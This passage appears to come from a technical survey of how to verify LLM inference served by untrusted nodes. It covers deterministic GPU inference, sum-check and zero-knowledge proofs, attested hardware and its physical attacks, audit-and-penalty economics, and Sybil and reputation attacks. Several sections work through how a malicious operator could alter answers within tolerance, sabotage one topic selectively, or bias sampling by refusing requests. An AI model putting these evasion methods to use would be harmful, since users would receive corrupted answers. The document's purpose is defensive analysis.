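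Even the tightest tolerance that accepts correct programs can also let mistakes through. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (Chen, 2026) studied models compressed to 8-bit whole numbers. Sums of whole numbers are exact, so two correct programs can differ only in the final operation, which scales the sum and rounds it to BF16. Chen planted five kinds of programming mistake in that operation, across 196 layers of a small model, and ran a suite of checks that tolerated a difference of one rounding step, the smallest tolerance that still accepts correct programs. Four of the five mistakes went undetected in all 4,704 tests. They changed results by exactly one rounding step or not at all, just as differences between correct programs do, so no threshold could have separated the two.

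Zamir's theorem rules out inferring that the answer is nearly right because each layer is nearly right, but it does not rule out every approximate check. In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) construct a proof system that gives a guarantee about the final answer even though the prover and the checker both round. The checker asks random questions that turn a claim about the output into a claim about the layer before it, and so on back to the input, which the checker knows. They set the permitted error at the input first and derive the limits for the other layers from it, so that an output that is too far off almost certainly leaves an error too large to pass the last check, at the input.

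An honest provider's error has to be much smaller than the error the checker accepts, and the number of extra bits of precision that guarantees this grows roughly in proportion to the depth of the computation. The result is also theoretical and covers only computations made of additions and multiplications, which leaves out steps like ReLU.

### Getting every bit the same

The remaining defense is to remove the tolerance. If all honest machines produce identical bits, then δ is zero, only one list of results passes, and Zamir's attacker has no permitted error to exploit. An ordinary hash is then enough to compare two activations. The node at fault is the one whose output differs at all from the correct result for the input it received.

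*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that works this way. Everyone who serves or checks a given request uses the same type of GPU, with the same drivers and software. Custom routines fix the order of additions in every sum, and a recorded seed fixes the choice of tokens. Two separate machines with H100 GPUs gave identical results in all 10,000 runs, and changing the batch size by 20% made no difference. The custom matrix routines ran at 95 to 99% of the speed of Nvidia's own, and a complete request took 1.8% longer.

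None of the results matched exactly between an H100 and an older A100. The scores differed by only about one ten-millionth, but an exact comparison fails on any difference.

A company that rents its hardware can follow this rule more easily than a network of volunteers can. Volunteers would have to form a separate pool for each type of GPU, and small pools are easier to take over. If 100 nodes hold a stage and are split equally among five types of GPU, each pool has 20 nodes. An attacker then needs 11 nodes for a majority in one pool, compared with 51 for a majority of the whole stage.

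Requiring results to match exactly also makes hardware faults look like attacks. During testing, Alves and colleagues found mismatches caused by faulty memory, and they now require error-correcting memory.

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that special routines are often unnecessary. Two widely used serving programs, unmodified, gave identical bits whenever the GPU type, software versions, number format and batch size were the same. The exceptions were a few routines for compressed models, in which the order of additions depends on timing. Most of these conditions stay fixed while a service runs, so the operator only has to record the batch size, one whole number per pass. The checker doesn't need to know what the other users in the batch wrote, because their text never affected the result.

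Two of Cankaya's findings are especially useful for chains. Splitting a model between layers, over one, two or four A100s, didn't change a single bit. The checker also doesn't need the same GPU, because a program running on an ordinary processor can exactly imitate the rounding of four types of Nvidia GPU. Cankaya tested the program mostly on individual blocks of a four-billion-parameter model, and on one complete pass. A processor is far slower than a GPU at this work, so the method seems better suited to settling disputes than to routine checks.

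The alternative is to make different GPUs produce the same results. Cooper and colleagues did this for matrix multiplication on three types of Nvidia GPU by fixing the order of the arithmetic. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) did the same for complete models, but with a much larger slowdown. A Llama model with one billion parameters took 58% longer on an A100 and 218% longer on a T4, an older and smaller card. The eight-billion-parameter version took 98% longer on a larger A100. Verde's software works only in 32-bit precision so far.

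In return, they get a much stronger way to settle disagreements. Two providers run the same request and hash the result of every operator. If their answers differ, a referee finds the first operator where the hashes differ and runs only that one. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, so the user can be the referee. The user gets the right answer as long as one of the two providers is honest, whereas an ordinary vote needs at least three providers, most of them honest. If both providers are dishonest, the user still gets a wrong answer.

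For the small Llama model on an A100, two runs with 58% overhead use about 3.2 times as much compute as one normal run, slightly more than a three-way vote. On identical hardware with EigenAI's overhead, two runs would use little more than twice as much. Networks that can require one type of GPU can therefore use the version of this check that is most reliable and needs the least compute.

Chen's results with compressed models suggest that part of the disagreement can be removed with very little effect on accuracy. The programs differed in the final step because it multiplies by scaling factors, and each multiplication can round the result. Multiplying by a power of two changes only a number's exponent, so it doesn't cause rounding. After Chen rebuilt the models with such factors, two GPU programs agreed to the last bit in all 196 layers of the smallest model, up from eight. They also produced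 identical answers to all eight test prompts at each of three model sizes. The models' average prediction error changed by between −0.28% and +0.48%. All the tests ran on one type of GPU, so they don't show whether results would match across different hardware.

These methods only help if someone repeats the request. Whoever repeats it has to see the prompt, and usually needs a machine that can run at least part of the model. EigenAI encrypts the published requests and decrypts them for a check only inside processors with a sealed-off area that even their owner is not supposed to be able to read. Its users therefore have to trust the makers of those processors.

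## Cryptographic proofs and attested hardware

All the checks so far need a second machine to rerun at least part of the model. A node can avoid this by sending a *succinct proof of inference* with its answer. This file shows that particular weights (the model's parameters), applied to this prompt with this random seed, give exactly this answer. It is called succinct because it is small and quick to check compared with the computation it covers. The proof identifies the weights by a *commitment*, a short value published in advance that, like a hash, fits only one set of weights. Anyone who downloads an open model can recompute the commitment to check the published value.

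A proof system is *sound* if a node with a false claim has almost no chance of producing a file that passes. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), that chance is about one in 10^31 per attempt. *Zero knowledge* is a separate property: the file reveals nothing except that the claim is true. Companies that keep their weights secret need it. Sable lacks it, and somebody who collected about 19,000 of its proofs could reconstruct all the weights. A network that serves open models can use proofs without zero knowledge because the weights are already public. It still has to protect prompts, because a single Sable proof that covers several users' requests would reveal each user's prompt to the others.

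### A sum-check on a small matrix product

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, and the standard way to prove it is the *sum-check protocol*. Suppose a node multiplies a matrix A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by a matrix B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and claims that the result C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The checker could redo all eight multiplications. Instead, it does this:

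1. It picks random weights for the rows, say −1 and 2, and for the columns, say −2 and 3. The weighted rows of A add up to (5, 6), and the weighted columns of B to (8, 10). Applying both sets of weights to C gives a single number, 100. If C is right, then 5·8 + 6·10 has to be 100.
2. The node draws a line through each pair of numbers. The expression 5 + t is 5 at t = 0 and 6 at t = 1, and 8 + 2t is 8 and 10. It multiplies the two and sends the checker the result, 2t² + 18t + 40.
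3. The checker adds the values of this polynomial at 0 and 1. They are 40 and 60, which make 100, as they should.
4. The checker picks a random t, say 4. The polynomial gives 144. The two lines give 9 and 16, whose product is also 144, so the checker accepts.

Suppose the node reports 51 instead of 50 in the last corner of C. The single number becomes 106, and the node needs a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to that. It could send 2t² + 24t + 40. At t = 4 this gives 168, but the lines still give 144, so the checker detects the error. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at no more than two points, so the error goes undetected only if the checker draws one of those, and Sable draws from about 2^124 numbers.

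The protocol saves nothing on a sum of two terms, but on longer sums every round halves the number of terms that remain, so a sum of 5,120 products (the width of the model in Solberg's main tests) shrinks to one product in 13 rounds. The checker then needs one value derived from the weights and one from the layer's input. The node supplies the weight value, with evidence that it matches the commitment. The input value becomes a new claim about the output of the layer below, and the protocol continues downward until it reaches the prompt, which the checker knows. In practice, the node derives the random numbers from a hash of everything it has written so far, which it can't steer, so the whole exchange fits in one file and needs no back-and-forth messages.

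Every step is an exact equation. Small errors therefore can't add up unnoticed, as they can when a checker approves each layer approximately.

### Softmax, rounding and integers

The sum-check handles additions and multiplications, but some steps of a model require other operations. In attention, a step called *softmax* turns scores into positive shares that add up to one by taking an exponential of each score and then dividing. Normalization, which keeps activations at a steady size, takes a square root and a division.

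Proof systems handle steps such as exponentials with lookup tables: the node shows that each input and its result appear together in a table of correct pairs. One lookup takes little computation, but attention needs many because it compares every token with all the earlier ones, separately in each of its parallel heads. For 4,096 tokens, Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, computes about 21 billion exponentials across its 64 layers, each with 40 heads. At 16,384 tokens, attention accounts for about half of the proving work.

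Rounding needs lookups too. To show that 1,000 divided by 7 rounds down to 142, the node supplies the remainder, 6, and the checker confirms that 7·142 + 6 = 1,000. But 7·100 + 300 is also 1,000, so the node must use a lookup to show that the remainder is smaller than 7.

A proof about floating-point arithmetic would have to fix the order of every addition and justify a huge number of roundings. Most systems avoid this by converting the model to integers, whose sums are exact in any order. In Sable, the weights become whole numbers from −127 to 127, with a separate scale. Sums must also stay small, because the proof uses modular arithmetic, which wraps around to zero at about 2.1 billion, and a sum past this limit could let a wrong result pass as correct. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the startup Attestable also converts its matrix products to integers and describes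 this as a temporary limitation.

Converting the model to integers changes it slightly. On ordinary text, Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely next token as the 16-bit original 86.3% of the time, compared with 95.5% for a common 8-bit floating-point version. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scores 81.8%, compared with 83.2% for the original. A network would have to serve the integer version to everyone, because a proof about that version can't verify an answer from the original.

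An integer model gives the same bits on any hardware, so a network serving one could also check a result by running the request once more and requiring an exact match.

### What a proof costs

zkLLM, from 2024, was the first of these systems to reach models with 13 billion parameters, and later papers disagree about how slow it was. Solberg quotes 803 seconds for a proof over 2,048 tokens, plus 986 seconds to commit to the model, once. Ong and colleagues arrived at 23 days to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens and 18 days to check it. Multiplying 986 and 803 seconds by 2,000 gives almost exactly those numbers, so they seem to have read the one-time commitment as the time per token to prove, and the proof as the time per token to check.

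Early proof systems covered little of the answer a user receives. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) as a partial implementation for a single token. DeepProve covers every token of the answer. It proves 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 86 for Google's more recent Gemma 3. Checking takes 1 to 3.7 seconds.

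FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, works on a far larger model, Llama 4 Maverick. The model has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. The only earlier proof of this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). FlashProve currently produces an 18.78-megabyte proof for a request of about 1,000 tokens, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*).

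| System | Model | Proving | Same work without a proof | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | about 0.4 s (estimate) | about 2,000 |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 174 tokens per minute | about 12,000 per minute on a laptop (estimate) | about 70 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 1.9 s as an integer model, about 1.1 s in 8-bit floating point | 50 to 90 |
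| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 110 tokens per second | about 8,000 to 10,000 per second per GPU | 72 to 94 |

The two estimates are rough. The zkLLM estimate assumes that an A100 GPU reaches 40% of its top speed while reading a finished text. The GPT-2 estimate assumes the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and a laptop that can read 50 gigabytes of memory per second. If the Gemma 3 model was also the smallest version, with 270 million parameters, the ratio is about 65. The first row is consistent with *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), in which a researcher wrote that proving had cost more than 1,000 times as much as running the model.

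FlashProve's rate of 110 tokens per second includes prompt tokens. Solberg points out that, by default, each proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens but verifies only the token that follows. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply, but to a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that somebody has cut short. Sable checks both the sampling and the stopping point.

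The ratios for Sable come from a test with very long prompts and only 16 generated tokens. Proving time depends on the total length, while ordinary generation is slow because it produces one token at a time. For a 2,048-token prompt and an answer of the same length, generation takes about 75 seconds at the 27.5 tokens per second that Solberg measured for one user, and the proof takes about 92 seconds. On a busy server that answers 32 users at once, the proof takes about 17 times as long as one user's share of the work. On a chain of home computers that generates one token per second, the user would hardly notice the extra minute and a half.

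The obstacle for such a network is finding someone to do the proving. For 4,096 tokens, Sable needs 37 gibibytes of GPU memory and 101 gibibytes of system memory, and FlashProve needs an 80-gigabyte GPU and about 290 gigabytes of system memory. Anyone with a machine like that could run a 32-billion-parameter model without joining a chain. A stranger could do the proving, because a sound proof doesn't depend on the prover's honesty, but the stranger would also see the prompt.

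Nodes can also share the work of proving. Gailly and colleagues spread a proof over several machines, which raised the speed to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute and reduced the memory each machine needed. In a chain, each node would naturally prove its own stage, and neighbors would commit to the same activation at the boundary between them. This would also identify a node that altered its result, because that node would have no valid proof.

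For an open model, a proof makes sense mainly when nobody trustworthy has a machine to replay the request, or when many people want to check the same answer. A Sable proof of 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. It is 135 mebibytes long, and one processor core checks it in 19 seconds, so a user without a GPU can check the whole answer. The user still relies on the software. Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's protocol correct in the proof assistant Lean, but Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match.

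### Proving only part of the work

Some designs avoid most of this overhead by not proving the whole computation. In *TensorCommitments* (Baser et al.), the node commits to the activations of all layers at once and sends a short tag with its answer. The user's machine then uses statistics of the weights to pick the layers that seem most important for the output, and asks the node to reveal values from them. For Llama 2, this adds 0.97% to the node's work, and checking takes 0.12% as long as an ordinary run.

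The node can't change an activation after committing to it, and this cryptographic guarantee is about as strong as Sable's. But the commitment doesn't show that the activation was correct. Baser and colleagues state that the protection against a wrong output is statistical and depends on which layers the user's machine picks, so for this purpose TensorCommitments is a spot check. It also needs a trusted party to set up the system. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) propose another protocol that replaces full proofs with samples, because full proofs can take hundreds of seconds per query.

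*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proves a random sample of the computation and leaves the model in its normal floating-point format, with a small tolerance for each operation. At the default setting, 315 samples make it nearly impossible for a provider to get away with faking half of the computation. That setting still allows a provider to fake slightly less than half of the computation, or to replace slightly less than half of the words. Lowering the limit to a tenth requires 2,073 samples and 6.6 times as much computation for the proof. The design targets cheating that saves money and explicitly excludes small changes to the output by a provider who has run the full computation, so it does little against malicious operators. If the altered operation accounts for a thousandth of the computation, a pool of 105 samples has about a 10% chance of including it.

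Another way to reduce computation is to have the user's machine check the answer as it arrives. The first step of the sum-check works without any proof if the user has prepared the random combination of the weights beforehand. In *Maverick* (2026), which shares its name with the Llama model, the server multiplies matrices by vectors and the client verifies the results against challenges that it refreshes in about 1.5 seconds. *Maverick* reports that the server does only ordinary inference and that the client needs up to 7 gigabytes of memory. For comparison, a FlashProve proof of one token after a 1,024-token prompt takes 58.8 seconds.

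### Attested hardware

*Attested hardware* replaces the mathematics with a signature. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a statement of what code it is running:

1. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the software that it loads.
2. The user sends a random number, so that the node can't reuse an old statement.
3. The chip signs the hash and the random number, together with a fresh key for encrypting messages.
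4. The user checks the manufacturer's certificate, compares the hash with that of the published serving software, and sends the prompt encrypted with the fresh key.

On attested hardware, the model runs in its normal number format at close to its normal speed. If the chip keeps its memory sealed, the operator can't read the prompt. None of the proofs above hides the prompt from the machine running the model.

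In exchange, according to Song, the user has to trust the manufacturer's master keys, the chip's built-in software (firmware), and the chip's resistance to *side channels*, which are indirect leaks through things like timing or power use. The published serving software also has to be free of malicious code and serious bugs, because the signature shows only which program ran. A chip with faulty memory will sign the correct hash and then compute wrong numbers.

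A network that required attested hardware would exclude most of the volunteers it was built for, because they don't own any. Nvidia offers this protection on its data-center GPUs, starting with the H100, but not on the GeForce cards in gaming computers.

Attested hardware is also least secure in a network of home computers, because the person the chip is supposed to keep out owns the machine. In October 2025, researchers published three attacks, named Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that tamper with the connection between a server's processor and its memory, using equipment that cost about $1,000 or less. WireTap and TEE.fail extracted signing keys, and anyone who has such a key can produce a false attestation that looks genuine, even from a machine with no protection. TEE.fail also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, because it relied on the processor next to them. Intel and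 AMD say their chips are not meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind. That may be reasonable for a guarded data center, where few people can get near the machines, but every operator in a volunteer network has physical access to their own machine.

### A node can still refuse

A proof or a signature shows that an answer is right, but it can't make a node send one. The node that wanted to corrupt answers about one medicine can drop those requests instead, though a missing answer doesn't mislead anyone.

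An operator can also use refusals to influence the answer. When a model picks its words at random, a node could decline requests until the user's random number leads to an answer that its operator likes. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals, or send the random number only after the node has committed to answering. Some refusals may be legitimate, because the integer model is undefined for any input that pushes a number out of its range. Solberg found no such input in 3.45 million tokens of real text or in 160 adversarial sequences, but an operator who knows the weights could search for one.

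## Audits, penalties and false identities

Checking every answer at least doubles the work, and proving every answer takes far more computation than that. A network can instead audit a small random share of its answers, by replay or by comparing fingerprints, and penalize anyone it catches. The aim is *deterrence*: an operator who only wants money has no reason to cheat if

p · d · L ≥ g,

where *p* is the chance of an audit, *d* is the chance that the audit detects the cheating, *L* is what the operator then loses, and *g* is the gain from cheating. Suppose an operator saves one cent on a job by running a smaller model. If the network audits one job in a thousand and nine audits in ten detect the smaller model, the penalty has to be at least $11.11.

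A large penalty allows a low audit rate, but penalties are hard to collect in an open network. The network cannot collect from an operator known only by a public key, except by taking funds it already holds.

### Unpaid earnings as a deposit

*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (October 2026) describes a design called the Open Inference Market, which withholds each payment for a confirmation window, such as seven days. If an audit confirms cheating, the operator loses all pending payments and any deposit made on joining, and the market suspends the identity. The design is for nodes that each hold a whole model, so a failed audit identifies the node to penalize.

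Operators mustn't know in advance which jobs the market will audit, and the market mustn't be able to pick its victims. The selection works like this:

1. Before the job starts, the market's server signs a record of the model, the settings and the price. The record also names a future round of public random numbers.
2. The node returns its answer. The node and the server both sign a receipt, which goes into a public log.
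3. Only then does the random number for that round appear. Anyone can hash it together with the receipt, and if the result is below a published threshold, an auditor checks the job.

To find the right audit rate, let *r* be the payment per job, λ the number of jobs per day and *W* the length of the window in days. An established node always has rλW in pending payments. If that is all it can lose, the rule for deterrence becomes p · d · rλW ≥ g. Cheating can't save more than the payment if honest work is profitable at all, so the paper cautiously sets g equal to r. The payment then cancels out:

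p ≥ 1 / (d · λ · W).

The number of audits per day is p times λ, so it has to be at least 1/(d · W), however busy the node is. A busier node has more to lose, which allows a smaller share of its requests to be audited. With d = 0.9, a seven-day window and twice the minimum number of audits for safety, this comes to 0.32 audits per node per day.

| Jobs per day | Pending payments | Share of jobs audited | Audits per day | Audits before the pending payments reach their full level |
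|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,400 | 1 in 630 | 0.32 | 16 |
| 2,000 | 14,000 | 1 in 6,300 | 0.32 | 21 |
| 20,000 | 140,000 | 1 in 63,000 | 0.32 | 26 |

A new node has no pending payments, so the market audits all of its first jobs and lowers the rate as payments build up. The node needs only about a ninth of one payment in advance, to make up for the one cheat in ten that an audit misses. Someone with a single GPU and no savings can therefore join.

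Audits sometimes convict honest nodes too. If this happens in a fraction *f* of audits, an honest operator loses p · f · rλW per job on average. At the lowest audit rate that still deters cheating, this equals r · f/d, so the share of honest income lost to false accusations is f/d. A longer window or a busier network doesn't change it. If operators will put up with losing 1% of their income, f/d can be at most 1%, which means f can be at most 0.9% when d is 0.9. (Doubling the audit rate for safety also doubles the loss, so f should then be below 0.45%.)

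The accuracy of real audits depends on the hardware and the model, and the paper's values of d and f are only examples. An early version of the market, BeeNet, is running with a seven-day window, and its operator does the replays. In a small test, 16 requests without random sampling produced identical text for each of two models. That is far too few requests to estimate a false-accusation rate below 1%, and the reported GPU type was the same for all of them. Prime Intellect's 37 false positives in four million samples would be well within the limit, but nobody knows its detection rate.

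### Making sure the checkers check

Audits have a lazy-operator problem of their own. If nearly all nodes are honest, a checker who reports "correct" every time without running anything will nearly always be right. Researchers call this the verifier's dilemma. *VeriLLM*, which is designed for models split into stages, makes checkers commit to their own results before they can see anyone else's:

1. Public randomness selects one node to run each stage and several verifiers from the other nodes with the same layers.
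2. Each verifier replays the stage on the recorded input and publishes a hash of the activation for the last token. The hash is of a kind that lets the verifier reveal single numbers later and prove that they belonged to the original array.
3. The verifiers then receive the node's activations, compare them with their own and commit to a verdict.
4. A random draw picks positions in the array, and each verifier reveals its numbers there. A program on a blockchain compares them, pays the verifiers who agree with the majority and takes money from the deposits of the others.

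A verifier that skips the computation has no numbers of its own to reveal. If it makes them up, they are unlikely to match, but it could copy the correct ones from the node if the two collude.

*VeriLLM* states that checking takes about 1% as much computation as inference. This figure comes from dividing the length of the prompt by the combined length of prompt and answer, so it holds only if the answer is 99 times as long as the prompt. For the 512-token prompt and 128-token answer in the system's own speed test, the same formula gives 80%. The measured times are more informative. The verifiers' replay took 33 milliseconds out of 1.37 seconds, or 2.4%, and the blockchain steps took another 1.1%. The replay adds only a short delay for the user, but several GPUs ran in parallel during it, so the total GPU time was a multiple of 33 milliseconds.

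The chosen thresholds detected 99.85% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.9% of honest runs. By the market's formula, honest operators would lose at least 1.9% of their income, nearly twice the example limit. VeriLLM therefore lets a rejected node appeal to a larger committee. In the example payoffs, a node loses 2 units if it accepts a rejection. If it appeals, it gains 6 if it wins and loses 10 if it doesn't. If *w* is the chance of winning, appealing is better when 6w − 10(1−w) > −2, which means w must be above one half. Honest nodes should then appeal and cheats should not, provided most of the possible verifiers are honest.

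The tests covered only cheating that saves work, so the results provide little evidence about an operator who does all the work and then changes a few numbers.

### Partial penalties

Many networks that use deposits take only part of the deposit for each offense. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, found that this can make repeated cheating profitable even when a single cheat isn't. (Restaking means using money already locked up as security for the Ethereum blockchain as a deposit for other services too.)

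With a deposit of $1,000, an audit rate of 1% and a penalty of 20% of the remaining deposit, the expected penalty for cheating once is initially $2, so an operator who saves $2 by cheating breaks even. After the first conviction, the deposit falls to $800 and the expected penalty to $1.60, but cheating still saves $2. Cheating is then profitable, and each further conviction makes it more so. The operator can never lose more than the deposit, while the savings continue as long as the node stays in the network.

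Shang and colleagues show that to rule this out, the expected penalty for the first cheat has to exceed the gain by a factor of at least

1 + δ · c · α / (1 − δ),

where *c* is the audit rate, α is the share of the deposit taken, and δ is roughly the chance that the operator is still in the network one day later. With an audit rate of 1%, a penalty of 20% and δ = 0.95, the factor is 1.038, a small correction. They calculated that a cheating operator could still earn 5.4 to 8.2% more than an honest one in EigenAI, 2.6 to 3.9% more in VeriLLM and 1.5 to 2.5% more in a third network, Sertn.

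The gap may be larger. Shang and colleagues estimate that 0.5 to 1.5% of operators leave per day, which implies a δ of about 0.985 to 0.995, but their calculations use 0.92 to 0.98. With the higher values, the correction in the example grows from about 4% to between 13 and 40%.

Taking the whole deposit at the first conviction closes the gap. The Open Inference Market does something close to this, although its paper does not fully analyze repeated cheating. Losing the whole deposit is harsh on an honest operator whose graphics card rounds unusually, which is another reason the rate of false accusations matters. Shang and colleagues propose a gentler scheme that bases audits and penalties on a node's history and releases the deposit gradually. In simulations, it reduced the profit from cheating by 31 to 54%.

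### The price of sabotage

So far, *g* has been the computing cost that a lazy operator saves, but for a malicious operator it is whatever the wrong answer is worth to them.

The market's own model can be used to estimate how much a saboteur would corrupt and what it would lose, assuming for simplicity that verdicts are instant. The market audits about 1.6 in 10,000 jobs from a node that handles 2,000 a day, and an audit detects cheating 90% of the time, so each corrupted answer has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of leading to a conviction. An established node that corrupts every answer would spoil 7,000 on average, over three and a half days, before the market catches it. It would then forfeit 14,000 payments, or two for each spoiled answer.

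Two payments can be worth very little. At BeeNet's published prices, a node's owner earns 5.6 cents per million tokens. If each answer has 1,000 tokens, the 14,000 forfeited payments total 78 cents. Even if the market audited every job, the expected penalty for one corrupted answer would be 71 cents. That would not deter someone who values a single false answer at a dollar, although the audits would find most of the corrupted answers.

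A bigger deposit doesn't solve this either. If somebody stands to gain $1,000 from a false answer and the chance of conviction is 1 in 7,000, the deposit would have to be $7 million.

Selective sabotage is cheaper still, because income from honest work covers the penalty. If the node corrupts only its answers about one medicine, which make up one job in a thousand, it spoils two answers a day and is convicted after 3,500 days on average, or more than nine years. By then it has handled seven million jobs, and the penalty, still 14,000 payments, is only 0.2% of what the operator has earned.

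The 90% detection rate is also optimistic. It may be reasonable for a node that runs a smaller model, but an attacker who keeps changes within the tolerance, as in Shi and colleagues' experiments, could push it close to zero, and penalties can't deter changes that audits don't detect.

The market's paper acknowledges that its calculation covers only saved computing and that an operator might profit in other ways, such as by reselling prompts. It responds by giving outside nodes only jobs that the requester has agreed to let strangers read. This limits the harm from operators reading prompts but does not protect against altered answers.

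### One operator with many names

An operator caught cheating can come back under a new name, and one who hasn't been caught can use many names at once. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) gave this problem its usual name. In a *Sybil attack*, one party presents several identities to a network that treats them as separate participants.

A participant can check in three ways whether two unfamiliar identities belong to different parties: by asking a trusted authority, by testing them, or by relying on what other participants say about them. Douceur shows that the last two methods have severe limits.

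A test for false identities can only require something that one machine couldn't do for two identities, such as solving two hard puzzles within a short time. The test has to be easy enough for the weakest machine the network is meant to admit, so an attacker with 50 times that machine's resources can pass it under 50 identities. All identities also have to take the test at the same time, because otherwise one machine can pass it under one identity after another, without limit.

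Storage is a partial exception, because a tester can repeatedly request random excerpts of the data an identity is supposed to store. This works only if each identity stores different data. The parameters of a model stage would not work, since an attacker could use one copy to answer for any number of identities.

Relying on other participants to vet newcomers is no safer. If a newcomer needs a certain number of existing members to vouch for it, an attacker who gets that many identities accepted can use them to admit as many more as it likes. Even an attacker with a single weak machine can get several identities accepted if members test newcomers at different times. If there are 1,000 honest members and a newcomer needs 50 of them to vouch for it, the attacker can present a different identity to each group of 50 and get 20 accepted.

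Douceur concludes that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under conditions that no large network can realistically meet. But using an authority is also difficult. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of the papers it covered either recommended certification or stated the problem without solving it. It also points out that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each participant gets only one certificate. For a network of volunteers, that would probably mean checking people's identity documents, and even then an attacker could pay others to register.

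### What a new identity costs

A network that can't stop false identities can discourage them by requiring something valuable for each one. Designs differ in what they require and whether the attacker gets it back.

VeriLLM draws the verifiers for a stage from nodes that declare they hold the same layers, so an attacker who concentrates identities at one stage can gain a majority there even if most of the network is honest. Each node must pay a deposit, which is returned after a waiting period when the node leaves. If 100 honest nodes hold a stage and the deposit is $1,000, the attacker needs 101 identities for a majority, or $101,000 in deposits. The attacker gets all of it back if nobody proves any cheating, and proof is difficult to obtain once the attacker has a majority. At 5% interest, a month of control would then cost about $420, plus the machines.

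*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) describes a form of probation for distributed training, in which newcomers earn trust by doing computation. A new participant computes its share of every training step and publishes a hash of the result, but the others don't use its work. Randomly chosen participants check some of these results. After *T* successful checks, the newcomer becomes trusted. A single missing or wrong result leads to a ban.

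This makes it pointless to split one GPU between several identities. Suppose an attacker computes honestly for identity A half the time and for identity B the other half. With T = 10, each identity has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all its checks, so the attacker can expect about 0.002 trusted identities, compared with one if the GPU had worked only for A. The number of trusted identities is then roughly proportional to the number of GPUs, which is about the best that Douceur's argument allows.

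The method works only if every identity has work to do at every step. In serving, a node is often idle between requests, so one GPU could answer for several identities in turn. A network could prevent this by sending requests to all newcomers at the same moment, but it would have to keep doing so after probation.

Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025), in *Fortytwo*, describe their company's network, in which each node runs a whole model and nodes rank one another's answers. As the entry cost, a newcomer has to answer test questions in the subjects it claims to be good at, with details changed at random so that it can't memorize the answers. The network also looks for groups of nodes that rank one another suspiciously highly and reduces their influence. In the company's simulations, false identities were never profitable if the tests cost much more than running a node. This result doesn't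 cover an attacker who is willing to lose money.

| Entry cost | What the newcomer gives | What limits the number of identities | What a patient attacker gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit (VeriLLM) | Money | The attacker's wealth | The whole deposit |
| Unpaid earnings (Open Inference Market) | Recent work | The number of jobs available | The payments, after seven days |
| Probation (*Secure Distributed Training at Scale*) | Computation that nobody uses | The number of GPUs | Trusted status |
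| Test questions (*Fortytwo*) | Answers to tests | The cost of the tests | Reputation |

### Earning trust first

A reputation system makes a node's later participation depend on its earlier behavior. In Larin and colleagues' system, accurate nodes gain more influence and a larger share of the income, while inactive nodes lose reputation. An operator can sell this reputation by selling the node's cryptographic key, though Larin and colleagues argue that nobody can buy reputation because it belongs to the key.

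An attacker can also earn a high reputation score. If the score is the share of correct answers, a node that gives corrupted answers only about one medicine, the subject of 0.1% of its queries, keeps a score of 99.9% even if the network detects every corrupted answer.

Some formulas forgive much more than that. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, study evaluators who score answers from 0 to 10. After each round, an evaluator's trust weight is multiplied by

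1 + λ · (0.5 − |s − c| / 10),

where *s* is the evaluator's score, *c* is the consensus score and λ here is a learning rate. The weight goes up whenever the two scores are less than five points apart. An evaluator who marks every answer four points too low therefore becomes more trusted each time, though more slowly than an honest one, and both end up at the same maximum weight. An evaluator who is honest nine times out of ten and eight points off the tenth time also gains trust on average. Tian and colleagues tested both steady and occasional manipulation, and found that using the median or discarding extreme scores made the consensus more robust than a simple average. Those methods limit the damage in each round, whether or not the evaluator has a good reputation.

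Probation has the same weakness over a longer period. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* states that an open network can't ban attackers for good, because they can return after another period of honest work. Returning takes about 125 steps with 100 participants, ten checks per step, attackers controlling a fifth of the computing power, and T = 10. The recommended probation is long enough for the model to recover from the last attack and make some progress before the attacker returns. This is a sensible standard for training, but in serving, later honest work doesn't correct a false answer.

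An attacker in the Open Inference Market doesn't have to behave honestly for long, because the audit rate for a new node falls in proportion to the number of jobs it has done. By the paper's formula, a node that answers its first 100 jobs honestly and then corrupts everything will return 100 corrupted results on average before it is convicted. At 2,000 jobs a day, the first 100 jobs take 72 minutes. The attacker forfeits about 200 payments, worth roughly one cent at BeeNet's prices, and can start again under a new name, while the market has to run about 11 audits each time.

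## Precedents: disrupting a hostile network by joining it

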